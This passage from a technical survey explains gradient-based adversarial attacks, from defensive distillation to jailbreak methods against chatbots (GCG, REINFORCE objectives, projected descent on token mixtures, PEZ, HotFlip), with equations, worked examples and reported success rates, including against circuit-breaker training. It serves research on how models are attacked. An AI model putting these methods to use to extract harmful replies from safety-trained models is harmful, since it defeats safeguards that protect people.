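### Defensive distillation

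Defensive distillation trains a classifier in two stages. The defender first trains a network, dividing its scores by a constant T, called the temperature, before the softmax. This makes the probabilities more even. The defender records this network's probabilities for the training images, then trains a second network of the same shape to reproduce them, again at temperature T. The second network is the one put into use, at temperature 1.

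Early results looked excellent. The success rate of existing attacks fell from 95 percent to 0.5 percent. On the digits, it fell with each increase in temperature, from 91 percent at T = 1 to 24 percent at T = 5 and 0.5 percent at T = 100.

Carlini and Wagner traced this to the size of the scores. Because training divides the scores by T, the network learns to make them about T times larger. They found that the absolute values of an image's scores added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in one distilled at T = 100. With scores that large and no division at test time, the softmax gives probabilities that a computer rounds to 0 and 1, and the gradient disappears. Multiplying all the scores by 100 does not change which one is highest, so the boundary between right and wrong answers can stay where it was even though the attacker has no gradient to follow towards it. The survey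 *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) mentions distillation as an example of gradient masking, a defence that hides the gradient.

The clipped margin skips the softmax, and the search over c adjusts for the larger scores. With this loss, Carlini and Wagner reached every target on the distilled networks. The average perturbation grew from 1.76 to 2.2 on the digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on the small photographs. They describe this as almost no protection, which seems fair for the digits but a little harsh for the photographs, where the length nearly doubled, though the attack still never failed. On the digits, the temperature had no visible effect on the length of the perturbation (a correlation of −0.05), so the steady improvement in the early results had come from attacks failing more often.

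If vanishing gradients caused those failures, dividing the scores by T again should make the old attacks work. It did for the cross-entropy attack of Szegedy and colleagues, but not for the fast gradient sign method, and Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain why. Their earlier short paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), used the same idea, with two other small changes, on an attack that alters only a few pixels. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4 percent of digit images, changing 4.7 percent of the pixels on average.

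They also broke the defence without using its gradients. They generated high-confidence adversarial images on an ordinary network and gave them to the distilled one. Nearly all of them worked at κ = 40, whereas κ = 20 had been enough between two ordinary networks.

### From one label to a whole reply

Attacks on chatbots usually minimize the cross-entropy of an agreeing opening with tokens z_1, …, z_n:

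L = −Σ_i log p(z_i | prompt, z_1, …, z_{i−1})

The margin carries over as a sum with one term for each target token:

L = Σ_i max( 0, max_{j≠z_i} s_j − s_{z_i} )

where the scores at position i assume that the model has already produced the earlier target tokens. This loss is zero when every target token has the highest score at its position (or ties for it). A chatbot that always picks the highest-scoring token then produces the whole target.

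The two losses can rank prompts differently. Suppose one prompt gives three target tokens the probabilities 0.4, 0.99 and 0.99, with some other token at 0.6 in the opening position, and a second prompt gives each target token 0.6. The cross-entropy is 0.94 for the first prompt and 1.53 for the second, so an attacker using it would keep the first. But the first prompt never produces the target, because the other token is more likely at the opening position, while the second prompt does. The margin loss is 0.41 for the first prompt and zero for the second.

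In *PAL*, Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024), including Wagner, tested whether this matters in practice. They built GCG++, an improved version of greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) that can use either loss. GCG is an attack that swaps the tokens of a prompt one at a time. They also varied whether the target began with a space, because Llama-2-7B is very likely to begin its reply with one. The table gives the percentage of 50 harmful requests for which the model produced the target word for word.

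| Target | Loss | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B | OpenChat-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No space | Cross-entropy | 78 | 90 | 76 |
| No space | Margin | 64 | 96 | 80 |
| Space | Cross-entropy | 80 | 22 | 54 |
| Space | Margin | 80 | 84 | 36 |

Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that the margin is generally as good as cross-entropy or better, but their numbers are less clear. The margin helps on Vicuna, but its success rate is 14 points lower than that of cross-entropy on Llama-2 without a space at the start of the target, and 18 points lower on OpenChat with one. The gains of 4 and 6 points in the second row amount to two or three requests. When they added the margin to the original GCG on Llama-2 and changed nothing else, success after 500 steps fell from 56 to 34 percent. The space could matter more than the loss. On Vicuna, it cut the success of cross-entropy from 90 to 22 percent.

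This result is weaker than the one on images. Judging from the formulas, this may be because the margin loss helped most on models so confident that the cross-entropy was nearly flat. An attack that raises the probability of an unlikely target avoids this problem, as long as the program computes the logarithm in a numerically stable way.

### What text attacks keep of the method

GCG++ takes only the loss from Carlini and Wagner's method. The attacker may fill a fixed number of positions with any tokens, so GCG++ has no term for the size of the change and no constant c to search for.

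Other text attacks do penalize the change but measure it differently. *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) attacks models that translate or summarize text. Like Carlini and Wagner's objective, its objective combines a clipped margin, here computed at each output position, with a weighted penalty on the perturbation. In one type of attack, the margin loss pushes every output word away from the original. In another, it pushes a chosen keyword into the output, using the smallest value over all positions so that the keyword can appear wherever it fits best.

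The squared length did not suit them, because it spreads the change over nearly every word of the input. Its slope is zero when a word has not moved, so any pull from the loss, however slight, shifts the word a little. Cheng and colleagues replaced it with the sum of the unsquared lengths, one for each word:

R(δ) = Σ_t ‖δ_t‖₂

The slope of this penalty is the same however short the shift is. A word therefore moves only if the loss pulls on it harder than the penalty does, so the attack changes only a few words.

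Guo and colleagues kept the clipped margin with its confidence κ, which they credit to Carlini and Wagner, but replaced the distance term with penalties for how unlikely the new text is under a language model and how much its meaning differs from the original. They optimize a probability for each possible token instead of a single shifted embedding. The attack cut BERT's accuracy at classifying news articles to 2.5 percent, compared with 10.6 percent under the best earlier attack.

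### Aiming at harmful replies in general

Carlini and Wagner chose f so that it reaches zero exactly when the attack succeeds. A loss on a fixed opening lacks this property if success means a harmful reply. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) show a prompt that gave the agreeing opening a probability above 60 percent, but the model then finished the reply harmlessly. An attack can also succeed without producing the target string, and only 6 of the 37 successful attacks by Sitawarin and colleagues on a version of GPT-3.5 produced it.

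Geisler and colleagues therefore dropped the requirement of one particular reply. They let the model answer, had a second model judge how harmful the answer was on a scale from 0 to 1, and looked for the prompt x with the highest expected score:

maximize E[R(y)], where y is a reply drawn from P(y | x)

If the judge's score is an accurate probability of harm, this is the probability that the prompt gets a harmful reply. The attacker cannot differentiate through the choice of a reply, since that is a list of tokens, but can rewrite the gradient as

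∇E[R(y)] = E[ R(y) ∇ log P(y | x) ]

which follows from ∇P = P ∇ log P. The right-hand side needs only sampled replies, their scores, and the gradient of the ordinary sequence loss for each. To reduce the noise, the attack subtracts from each reply's score the average score of the others. Three replies scored 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 would get weights of 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4, so the next step makes the harmful reply more likely and the harmless ones less likely. A fixed target is the special case in which the attack always "samples" the same reply and gives it a score of 1.

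At the start, the model still refuses, so random sampling would find few harmful replies. The attack therefore uses up to four replies: the usual agreeing opening, a random reply, the reply made of the highest-scoring tokens, and the most likely harmful reply found so far. On Llama 3 8B, adding the random reply alone brought practically no improvement, and most of the gain came with the last two.

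Geisler and colleagues used the new objective in GCG and in their own projected gradient descent for text, and left the other settings of both attacks mostly unchanged. The table shows success rates in percent on 200 HarmBench requests.

| Model | GCG, fixed target | GCG, expected reward | Projected descent, fixed target | Projected descent, expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57 | 88 | 56 | 82 |
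| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63 | 87 | 54 | 84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56 | 17 | 22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 73 | 57 | 69 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86 | 95 | 87 | 94 |

The rate rose in all ten comparisons, although by only 5 points for projected descent on Llama 2. In the GCG runs, the same judge guided the attack and marked the results, so some of the improvement could come from replies that the judge wrongly counted as successes. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the projected descent runs used a different judge for guidance and the rate still rose on every model.

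They also attacked a version of Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to resist harmful requests with a method called circuit breakers. GCG succeeded on 2 percent of the requests with a fixed target and on 23 percent with the expected reward. The paper's summary gives 50 percent, but that figure covers only requests for which an attack on the undefended Llama 3 had already succeeded, and the new attack started from the harmful replies that the earlier one had produced. The model had therefore seemed to resist most of those 23 percent of requests only because of the choice of loss.

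## Turning a continuous change into words

On the word scorer, the Carlini and Wagner attack ended at (0.72, −0.26). The nearest word to that point is D, and rounding to it undoes the attack. Projected gradient descent ended at (1, −1), which is farther from every word. The nearest word there is B, which is 0.41 away and has a margin of −0.25. This attack still works after rounding, but it loses half the margin it had gained.

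The smallest successful change is the easiest for rounding to undo, because it only just reaches the boundary. It also points exactly against the gradient of the margin, because otherwise a shorter change would have reached the boundary. At (0.72, −0.26) that gradient is (−0.73, 0.26). Moving back towards the original word therefore raises the margin faster than any other move of the same length, and D lies slightly back in that direction.

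Setting κ above zero allows for some rounding error. A small displacement r changes the margin by about ∇m · r, so a point with a margin of −κ can tolerate any displacement shorter than about κ/‖∇m‖. For the κ of 0.1 that made the attack on the word scorer succeed, this distance is 0.12, but the nearest word, B, is 0.27 away. The attack succeeded only because B happens to fool the scorer. A larger κ makes it more likely that the nearest word will fool the scorer, but the attack still doesn't account for where the words are. In a prompt with twenty free positions, the attacker must round twenty embeddings at once, and the errors can add up.

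*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by Khashabi and colleagues that rounding a well-trained list of embeddings to the nearest tokens makes it perform much worse. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to account for the vocabulary during the search, instead of rounding once at the end.

### Sampling from a distribution over tokens

Guo and colleagues search for a probability distribution over tokens. At each position the attacker keeps one adjustable coefficient Θ_j for every token j in the vocabulary, and the softmax turns these coefficients into probabilities π_j. The model can take such a distribution as input if the embedding lookup becomes a weighted average:

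e(π) = Σ_j π_j e(j)

When one token has all the weight, this is the ordinary lookup. Otherwise it is a relaxation, which replaces the choice of one token with a mixture so that the attacker can follow gradients. In the word scorer, an equal mixture of B and D gives the point (0.75, −0.3), with a margin of −0.03. A mixture always lies between the words it contains, so no mixture of the toy words can reach (1, −1).

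A mixture can still be a poor guide to what single tokens do. Guo and colleagues bring the mixtures closer to single tokens with a formula called the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise g_j to each coefficient:

π̃_j = exp((Θ_j + g_j)/T) / Σ_v exp((Θ_v + g_v)/T)

The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, which a program can generate as −log(−log u) from a random number u between 0 and 1. The token with the largest Θ_j + g_j is then an exact random draw from the probabilities π. A lower temperature T gives that token more of the weight. Suppose three tokens have coefficients 1.0, 0.5 and 0, and the noise values are 0.2, 1.1 and −0.3, so the sums are 1.2, 1.6 and −0.3. At T = 1 the weights are 0.37, 0.55 and 0.08, and at T = 0.1 they are 0.02, 0.98 and almost zero.

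The noise doesn't depend on the coefficients Θ, so the gradient of the loss can pass through the formula to them. The attack draws new noise at every step, so it lowers the average loss over many draws. At the end, the attacker samples real token sequences from the probabilities and can keep sampling until one works. Guo and colleagues also used these sequences against other models, since checking whether a sequence works requires only the model's final answer.

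If the temperature T is high, the model receives mixtures that look little like tokens, but if T is very low, the gradient almost disappears. The gradient shrinks because a token's weight changes with its own coefficient at the rate π̃_j(1 − π̃_j)/T. For the second token in the example, this rate is 0.25 at T = 1 and about 0.0000001 at T = 0.02.

Another weakness, which Geisler and colleagues point out, is that a low temperature makes each draw look like a single token, but nothing pushes the underlying probabilities towards a single token. If the best token at each of twenty positions has a probability of 90 percent, a random draw contains all twenty only 12 percent of the time.

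### Rounding before each gradient

An attacker can also stay close to the vocabulary by rounding to the nearest word after every step, but the attack can then stall. Suppose the attack on the word scorer starts at D, where the gradient of the margin is (−0.6, 0.2). A step of size 0.2 against the gradient leads to (0.72, −0.04). The nearest word is still D, so rounding returns the attack to D, and the same thing happens at every later step. Wen and colleagues describe this problem in earlier methods for optimizing prompts, which needed careful tuning of the step size when the neighbouring tokens were far away.

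The PEZ method keeps two versions of the prompt, one made of real tokens and one made of unrestricted embeddings. Each iteration rounds the unrestricted copy to the nearest tokens, computes the gradient at those tokens, and applies the step to the unrestricted copy, so small steps can add up. Starting from D, the unrestricted copy moves by (0.12, −0.04) each time, since the gradient at D stays the same. After three steps it is at (0.96, −0.12), still nearest to D. After the fourth it is at (1.08, −0.16), nearest to B, the word that works.

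Wen and colleagues took the idea from work on training networks whose weights can take only a few values, such as −1 and 1. Researchers in that field first rounded the weights after every step, and later got better accuracy by keeping a continuous copy of them.

The main test of PEZ, which was not designed to attack chatbots, was to find a text prompt that would make an image generator reproduce a given picture. The program optimized eight tokens for 3,000 steps so that their encoding matched the picture's in CLIP, a model that compares text with images. The similarity between the generated picture and the original, measured with a larger version of CLIP, averaged between 0.60 and 0.71 across four collections of pictures. Eight unrestricted embeddings reached only 0.41 to 0.55, despite having far more freedom. The embeddings transferred poorly from CLIP to the generator, even though the two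 shared the same text encoder. Real tokens may therefore be the better choice when the attacker cannot optimize on the exact system they want to affect. Many systems also accept only text.

The gradient at a real token is accurate for that token, but it is a less reliable guide to the word the copy will reach next, which may be far away. A run can therefore reach a good prompt and then leave it. Wen and colleagues' version of PEZ returns the last prompt, whereas *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) ran it for 3,000 steps and kept the best one. The method is still in use, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) tries it as an alternative to greedy coordinate gradient. However, Geisler and colleagues describe the success of both PEZ and the Gumbel-softmax attack before 2024 as negligible on chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests.

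### Projected descent on token mixtures

Geisler and colleagues kept the mixtures but removed the Gumbel noise and optimized the weights directly. Each position has a row of weights, one per token in the vocabulary, which must be nonnegative and add up to 1. The set of all such rows is called the probability simplex. Each iteration takes a gradient step on the weights, projects every row back onto the simplex, makes the row more concentrated, and picks the token with the largest weight at each position. It then runs the model on the chosen tokens to measure their loss. The attack returns the token sequence with the lowest loss from any iteration.

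Suppose the vocabulary contains only D, B and A, in that order, and a gradient step leaves one row at (0.7, 0.6, −0.1). The third weight is negative and the sum is 1.2. The nearest valid row comes from subtracting the same threshold ψ from every weight and setting anything negative to zero:

ψ = (μ_1 + … + μ_ρ − 1) / ρ,  p_i = max(s_i − ψ, 0)

Here s is the row before projection, μ_1, μ_2 and so on are its weights from largest to smallest, and ρ is the number of weights that stay positive. To find ρ, the program takes the largest i for which μ_i exceeds the threshold computed from the i largest weights. For the row (0.7, 0.6, −0.1), the threshold from the two largest weights is (0.7 + 0.6 − 1)/2 = 0.15, which 0.6 exceeds. The threshold from all three is (1.2 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.067, which −0.1 does not exceed. So ρ is 2, the threshold ψ is 0.15, and the row becomes (0.55, 0.45, 0).

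This projection sets small weights to exactly zero, which a softmax never does. On one example prompt for Falcon-7B-instruct, the average number of tokens with nonzero weight at each position fell from about 65,000 to 10. Ten choices at each of twenty positions still give 10^20 combinations.

The next operation makes the row more concentrated. Geisler and colleagues call it the entropy projection, and measure the spread of a row by its Gini index:

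S(p) = 1 − Σ_i p_i²

The index is 0 for a single token and close to 1 for an even mixture of many. The row (0.55, 0.45, 0) has an index of 0.495. Suppose the target is 0.32. If k tokens have weight and c is the even mixture of those k tokens, the squared distance from p to c is Σ_i p_i² − 1/k. All rows with the target index therefore lie at the same distance from c:

R = √(1 − S − 1/k)

In the example, c is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and R is √0.18, or 0.424. The row is 0.071 from c, a sixth of R, so the program moves it six times as far from c in the same direction. This gives (0.8, 0.2, 0), whose index is 0.32. If the move makes a weight negative, the program applies the simplex projection again. The projected row can then miss the target index, but repeated iterations eventually reach it.

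(The pseudocode in both the 2024 paper and its 2025 successor has the test for when to do this the wrong way round. As printed, it would leave (0.55, 0.45, 0) alone and spread out rows that are already concentrated, which contradicts the stated purpose.)

The word scorer shows what the entropy projection is for:

| Stage | Weights on D, B and A | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| After simplex projection | (0.55, 0.45, 0) | −0.01 |
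| After entropy projection | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | 0.08 |
| Largest weight only | (1, 0, 0) | 0.14 |

The first mixture fools the scorer, but the token it leads to does not, so an attack that checked only the mixture would stop too early. After the entropy projection, the mixture no longer fools the scorer, and the search continues by computing the next gradient at a point closer to a real token. There, extra weight on B lowers the margin at a rate of 0.73, against 0.40 for D and 0.41 for A. A step of size 2 gives (1.59, 1.66, 0.82). The simplex projection turns this into (0.46, 0.54, 0), and the entropy projection then turns that into (0.2, 0.8, 0). B now has the largest weight, and the attack succeeds.

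With a step size of 1, the row would only reach (0.63, 0.37, 0), and the entropy projection would return it to (0.8, 0.2, 0) at every step. Without the entropy projection, a second step of size 1 would put B ahead. A constant, strong entropy projection can therefore lock in an early choice of token. Geisler and colleagues strengthen the projection gradually at the start, then repeatedly weaken and restore it together with the step size. If the best prompt has not improved for some time, the attack returns to that prompt. In their 2025 version, it may instead continue from a prompt that worked well for another request in the same batch.

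The 2024 attack can also change the length of the prompt. Each position has a number m between 0 and 1, and the attack adds log m to the attention scores for that position. Since attention takes the exponential of the scores, m = 0.5 halves the position's weight before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, and m = 0 removes its influence entirely. The attack can add or remove a token gradually by using the gradient with respect to m.

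Flexible length and the entropy projection made little difference when Geisler and colleagues tested them on Vicuna 7B. Without either, the average cross-entropy of the target was 0.092. Flexible length lowered it to 0.085, and both together lowered it to 0.078, with standard errors between 0.009 and 0.014. With both, the target's typical probability rose from about 91 to 92 percent, which could be chance. They conclude that most of the improvement over the Gumbel-softmax attack came from the choice of relaxation. In the paper's summary they credit careful control of relaxation error, but this test suggests that the simplex projection contributed far more to that control than the entropy projection did.

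### When tokens change on the way to the model

Even a sequence of real tokens may not reach the model intact. An attacker who types into a chatbot submits text, which the tokenizer then splits into tokens. Suppose the vocabulary contains the tokens "co", "ld" and "cold", and the attack produces "co" followed by "ld". Written out as text, they spell the original word, "cold", which the tokenizer may well encode as a single token. The model then receives different embeddings and a prompt that is one token shorter, so the loss computed during the attack was for a different input.

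The 2025 version of the attack by Geisler and colleagues deals with this by taking the tokens with the largest weights, decoding them into text and encoding the text again, so that the loss is measured on the sequence the model would receive. Greedy coordinate gradient usually discards candidates that change when decoded and re-encoded. An attacker who runs the model on their own computer can avoid the problem by giving it the token numbers directly, but an attack that succeeds this way may not work as typed text.

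### The results of 2024

In 2024, Geisler and colleagues used 100 harmful requests to compare their attack with the Gumbel-softmax attack and greedy coordinate gradient, the strongest method at the time. The table gives the results for Vicuna 1.3 7B after 60 seconds per request.

| Attack | Success rate (percent) | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Projected descent on mixtures | 87 | 28.2 |
| Greedy coordinate gradient | 83 | 0.3 |
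| Gumbel-softmax | 40 | 29.3 |

The difference of four percentage points between projected descent and greedy coordinate gradient is too small to show which is better on 100 requests. The larger claim was that projected descent reached the same results up to ten times faster. It takes about 1,700 steps a minute, compared with 18 for greedy coordinate gradient, which tests many candidate prompts at each step. The comparison with the Gumbel-softmax attack is more informative about the method, because both take steps at nearly the same rate and both use mixtures of tokens.

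The time per request is an average over 25 requests attacked in parallel, so a batch took 25 minutes. Someone with only one request would probably see less of an advantage. The team also tuned the settings on the same Vicuna model, using 50 of the requests. They ran a similar search over settings for the Gumbel-softmax attack, so weak tuning is unlikely to explain its low score.

They judged success by pattern matching, which looks for stock phrases in the reply. Like the phrase search of Schwinn and colleagues, this can count a harmless reply as a success. It can also miss a real success, because some replies begin with a refusal and then give the harmful answer, as Geisler and colleagues found in 2025. The 40 percent for Gumbel-softmax looks odd, because the same paper reports that this attack barely achieved a meaningful probability of the target reply and calls it virtually unable to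 fool such models. Some of those successes may be replies that contained no refusal but also little of what the attacker wanted.

The result for projected gradient descent on Vicuna seems more reliable, because the 2025 experiments, which used a model as judge, found the same success rate with a fixed target on a later version of Vicuna, though they used different requests and up to 5,000 steps. The much lower rate on Llama 2 suggests that success on Vicuna is weak evidence of success on models with stronger safety training.

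### Exponentiated gradient descent

The simplex projection is necessary because an ordinary gradient step adds and subtracts, which can make weights negative. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, multiply instead:

p_j ← p_j exp(−η g_j) / Σ_v p_v exp(−η g_v)

where g_j is the slope of the loss for token j's weight and η is the step size. An exponential is always positive, so no weight can become negative, and the division makes the row add up to 1. That division is itself a projection, if the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions, replaces ordinary distance. The program no longer needs to sort the whole vocabulary at every position to find the threshold.

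Suppose the weights on D, B and A start at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The slopes of the margin are −0.39, −0.74 and −0.38, so with η = 1 the attack multiplies the weights by 1.48, 2.10 and 1.46. Dividing the new weights by their sum gives (0.53, 0.38, 0.09). A second step gives (0.46, 0.47, 0.07), so B now has the largest weight.

The disadvantage is that a weight can shrink but never reaches zero, so the mixture may stay spread over many tokens. Biswas and colleagues add two penalties to the loss, one for spread-out rows and one for the difference between each row and its largest token. As in the attack by Geisler and colleagues, the program takes the largest entry in each row after every step, measures the loss on the resulting sequence and saves the best one.

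Biswas and colleagues also prove that the basic update converges to a critical point of the loss if the loss is smooth enough and the steps are small. They note that the proof doesn't apply to models built with ReLU, a common function with a kink at zero, or to the version they ran, which uses the Adam optimizer. The proof also covers only mixtures of tokens, so the tokens with the largest weights at a critical point may still fail, as D did in the table above.

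The experiments covered five open models of about 7 billion parameters and four collections of harmful requests, with other language models as judges. Biswas and colleagues report a higher success rate and better efficiency than greedy coordinate gradient, projected descent on mixtures, and the embedding attack of Schwinn and colleagues, whose results they rounded to the nearest tokens. The comparison with projected descent is the least certain. Geisler and colleagues had not published their code, so Biswas and colleagues wrote their own version, with a step size less than a tenth of the one Geisler and colleagues used in 2025. They also gave every method the same number of steps. Projected descent takes many quick steps, so limiting steps rather than time may have put it at a disadvantage.

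A follow-up, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025), uses the same update to find suffixes that work for several requests at once and reports that some also worked on other models.

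## Using the gradient to choose replacement words

Attacks on token mixtures run the model on inputs that no text could produce, so the attacker must convert the result back into words. An attacker can avoid this by keeping real tokens in the prompt at every step. The attacker then uses the gradient only to estimate how much each possible token swap would change the loss, and chooses which swaps to try based on those estimates.

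### Estimating the effect of a swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, developed this idea for a classifier that reads news articles one character at a time. Each character enters the model as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place that stands for that character. Replacing character a with character b changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is

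ΔL ≈ ∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

The embedding lookup in a language model is the same as multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding table. For tokens, the estimate therefore becomes

ΔL ≈ ∇_{e_i}L · ( e(b) − e(a) )

where e_i is the embedding at position i before the swap. This is the usual local forecast, g · δ, with δ equal to the jump from one token to another. The derivatives with respect to the one-hot entries are also the slopes that projected descent uses to move weight between tokens, but here the attacker measures them only at real text.

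One forward pass and one backward pass give the estimates for every swap at every position. Testing each swap directly would take 13,800 forward passes for an article of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70.

To change several characters, Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising versions of the text and recomputes the gradient after each change. The attack could change up to 10 percent of the characters, and it fooled the classifier on more than 90 percent of the articles, even when the classifier had to choose a wrong label with 90 percent confidence for the attack to count as a success. Human readers' median accuracy at sorting the articles fell only from 87.49 to 85.71 percent.

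Swapping whole words was harder, because a new word can change the meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only swaps between words with similar embeddings and the same part of speech. Under these rules, they could make a film review classifier err on only 41 reviews, 2 percent of those it had classified correctly.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also trained the news classifier on articles with swapped characters, which reduced the attack's success rate from 98.16 to 69.32 percent. Training on shifted embeddings, as Miyato and colleagues had done, reduced it only to 87.43 percent. The comparison favours the first method because the attack used in the test also swapped characters.

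### Checking the estimate on the toy words

In the word scorer, the gradient of the margin at the original word is (−0.6, −0.1), so the estimated margin after a swap is 0.5 − 0.6δ1 − 0.1δ2.

| Word | Estimated margin | True margin |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.12 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.02 | −0.25 |
| D | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The estimate leaves out the product term, which adds 0.36 to the margin for A and subtracts 0.27 for B. For D the product term is zero, so the estimate is exact. An attacker who relied on the estimate alone would choose A, which fails. An attacker who instead ran the model on the two words with the best estimates would find B in two forward passes.

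An attacker who chose A could still reach B by computing the gradient again at A, which requires another backward pass. The gradient there is (−0.2, 0.35), so the estimated margin for B is 0.24 − 0.35 × 1.4 = −0.25. This estimate is exact because A and B differ in only one coordinate.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *TAO-Attack* that ranking swaps this way has a general flaw. The estimate multiplies the length of the jump by how well its direction matches the gradient, so a distant token can rank above a nearer one that lies in a better direction. Word A, the farthest of the four from the original, is an example. Xu and colleagues therefore shortlist tokens by direction alone and only then consider the length of the jump.

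On the toy words, their rule would do worse. D and A have the best directions, with cosines of 0.99 and 0.85, so a shortlist of two would leave out B, at 0.73. This example shows that a good direction at the starting point doesn't guarantee a good swap, though four invented words are no evidence about a real vocabulary.

### From universal triggers to greedy coordinate gradient

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for short sequences of tokens that cause a chosen output when placed in front of any input. Their search starts from a repeated filler word such as "the". It averages the gradient over a batch of inputs, so a swap gets a good estimate only if it should help on many of them. At each position, from left to right, the search shortlists the tokens with the best estimates and ranks them by their actual loss on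 the batch.

Adding three words reduced a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2 to 29.1 percent. When a model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, adding a single word reduced its accuracy from 89.94 to 0.55 percent on pairs where it does follow. Wallace and colleagues also tried projected gradient descent, but the linear estimate converged faster.

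In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used a similar search for a different purpose, to find prompts that would reveal what BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, had learned about tasks such as recalling facts. Their program tests the changed prompts on a separate batch of data and keeps the best token.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, turned the method against chatbots. (Carlini was one of them.) Their attack, greedy coordinate gradient, usually adds a block of free tokens after a harmful request and aims for an agreeing opening. Following the listing in *Talking Nonsense* (2024), each step works like this:

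1. Compute the loss and its gradient for the current prompt.
2. At every free position, shortlist the k tokens with the best estimates.
3. Make B candidate prompts, each with one token replaced at random from a shortlist.
4. Run the model on every candidate and keep the one with the lowest true loss.

*ADAPT* (2026) states the assumption behind the shortlist, which is that a token's gradient entry predicts how the loss will change if that token is swapped in. The prediction doesn't need to be exact, because the last step measures the loss directly.

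*Talking Nonsense* used 20 free positions, a shortlist of 256 tokens for each, and 256 candidates per step. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 possible single swaps. The attack uses the gradient to narrow these to 5,120, draws 256 of them at random, and selects the one with the lowest true loss. In the listing, this candidate replaces the current prompt even if its loss is higher, so the loss can increase during a run before it improves.

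Most of the computing time goes into testing candidates. A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so computing the gradient, which requires one of each, takes about as much work as three forward passes. Testing the candidates takes 256. In HotFlip, the gradient saved the attacker thousands of forward passes per step. Here, skipping the gradient would save about 1 percent of the work, so it is worth computing if it improves the candidates even slightly.

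### Success rates reported in 2026

Ciosek and colleagues ran greedy coordinate gradient on the same three chatbots they had attacked through embeddings. On the HarmBench requests, it succeeded on 5.0 percent with Qwen3-4B (95 percent interval 2.8 to 7.5), 49.4 percent with Qwen2.5-3B (44.1 to 54.7) and 17.2 percent with Llama-2-7B (13.1 to 21.6). On JailbreakBench, the rates were 0, 60 and 21 percent, respectively.

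Ten projected steps on embeddings did better than the token attack on all three models, by 23 to 32 percentage points on HarmBench. The real gap may be larger, because the embedding tests left out requests that a model answered without any attack, while the token tests seem to have included all 320.

When Ciosek and colleagues added random tokens to each HarmBench request instead of searching for good ones, the attack succeeded on 5.9 percent of requests with Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1 percent with Llama-2-7B. Searching therefore raised the success rate greatly on Qwen2.5-3B but only about doubled it on Llama-2-7B.

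Other researchers have reported higher rates for the same attack on Llama-2-7B. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) reported a rate of 40 percent on requests from Zou and colleagues' AdvBench collection. The table also includes results from Xu and colleagues and from Geisler and colleagues. The Geisler figure is for a fixed target.

| Study | Requests | Success rate (percent) |
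|---|---|---|
| Ciosek and colleagues | HarmBench | 17.2 |
| Geisler and colleagues | HarmBench | 32 |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | AdvBench | 40 |
| Xu and colleagues | AdvBench | 54 |

The two rates on AdvBench are higher than the two on HarmBench, but the studies also differed in how long they ran the attack and how they judged the replies. Ciosek and colleagues processed about one request every ten seconds on this model, which is very fast for this attack, so a longer run might well have succeeded more often.

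The choice of model affects the success rate even more. In the tests by Eddoubi and colleagues, the rate was 94 percent on Mistral-7B, 91 percent on Vicuna-7B, 45 percent on Qwen2.5-7B and 11 percent on a DeepSeek chatbot of the same size. Placing the free tokens before the request instead of after it raised the rate on Qwen2.5-7B to 60 percent but lowered it on Mistral-7B to 71 percent. A success rate for greedy coordinate gradient therefore means little unless it is reported with the model, the requests, the judge, the length of the run and the position of the tokens.

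### Thirty-three attacks with equal computing power

*Claudini* (2026) avoids most of these differences by testing 33 attacks under the same conditions. Each attack could choose 15 tokens and had to make a model reply with ten particular tokens. Those ten were chosen at random from the vocabulary, so there was no harmful request and no refusal to overcome. Each run was limited to 10^17 arithmetic operations. The researchers removed features designed for harmful requests, such as judges and handwritten prompt templates.

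Some of the attacks use no gradients. One is a random search that keeps a change to the prompt if it lowers the loss. Another is RAILS, from *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026), which makes random swaps and continues from the best candidate in each batch. The table shows the loss on the random targets for nine of the attacks. A lower loss is better.

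| Attack | Uses gradients | Llama-2-7B | Average over five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy coordinate gradient | yes | 4.15 | 4.43 |
| Projected descent on mixtures | yes | 3.54 | 4.44 |
| Universal triggers | yes | 8.12 | 8.23 |
| AutoPrompt | yes | 7.55 | 9.24 |
| LLS | no | 8.66 | 10.51 |
| Gumbel-softmax | yes | 12.15 | 11.01 |
| PEZ | yes | 10.86 | 11.21 |
| Random search | no | 9.82 | 12.33 |
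| RAILS | no | 11.11 | 13.01 |

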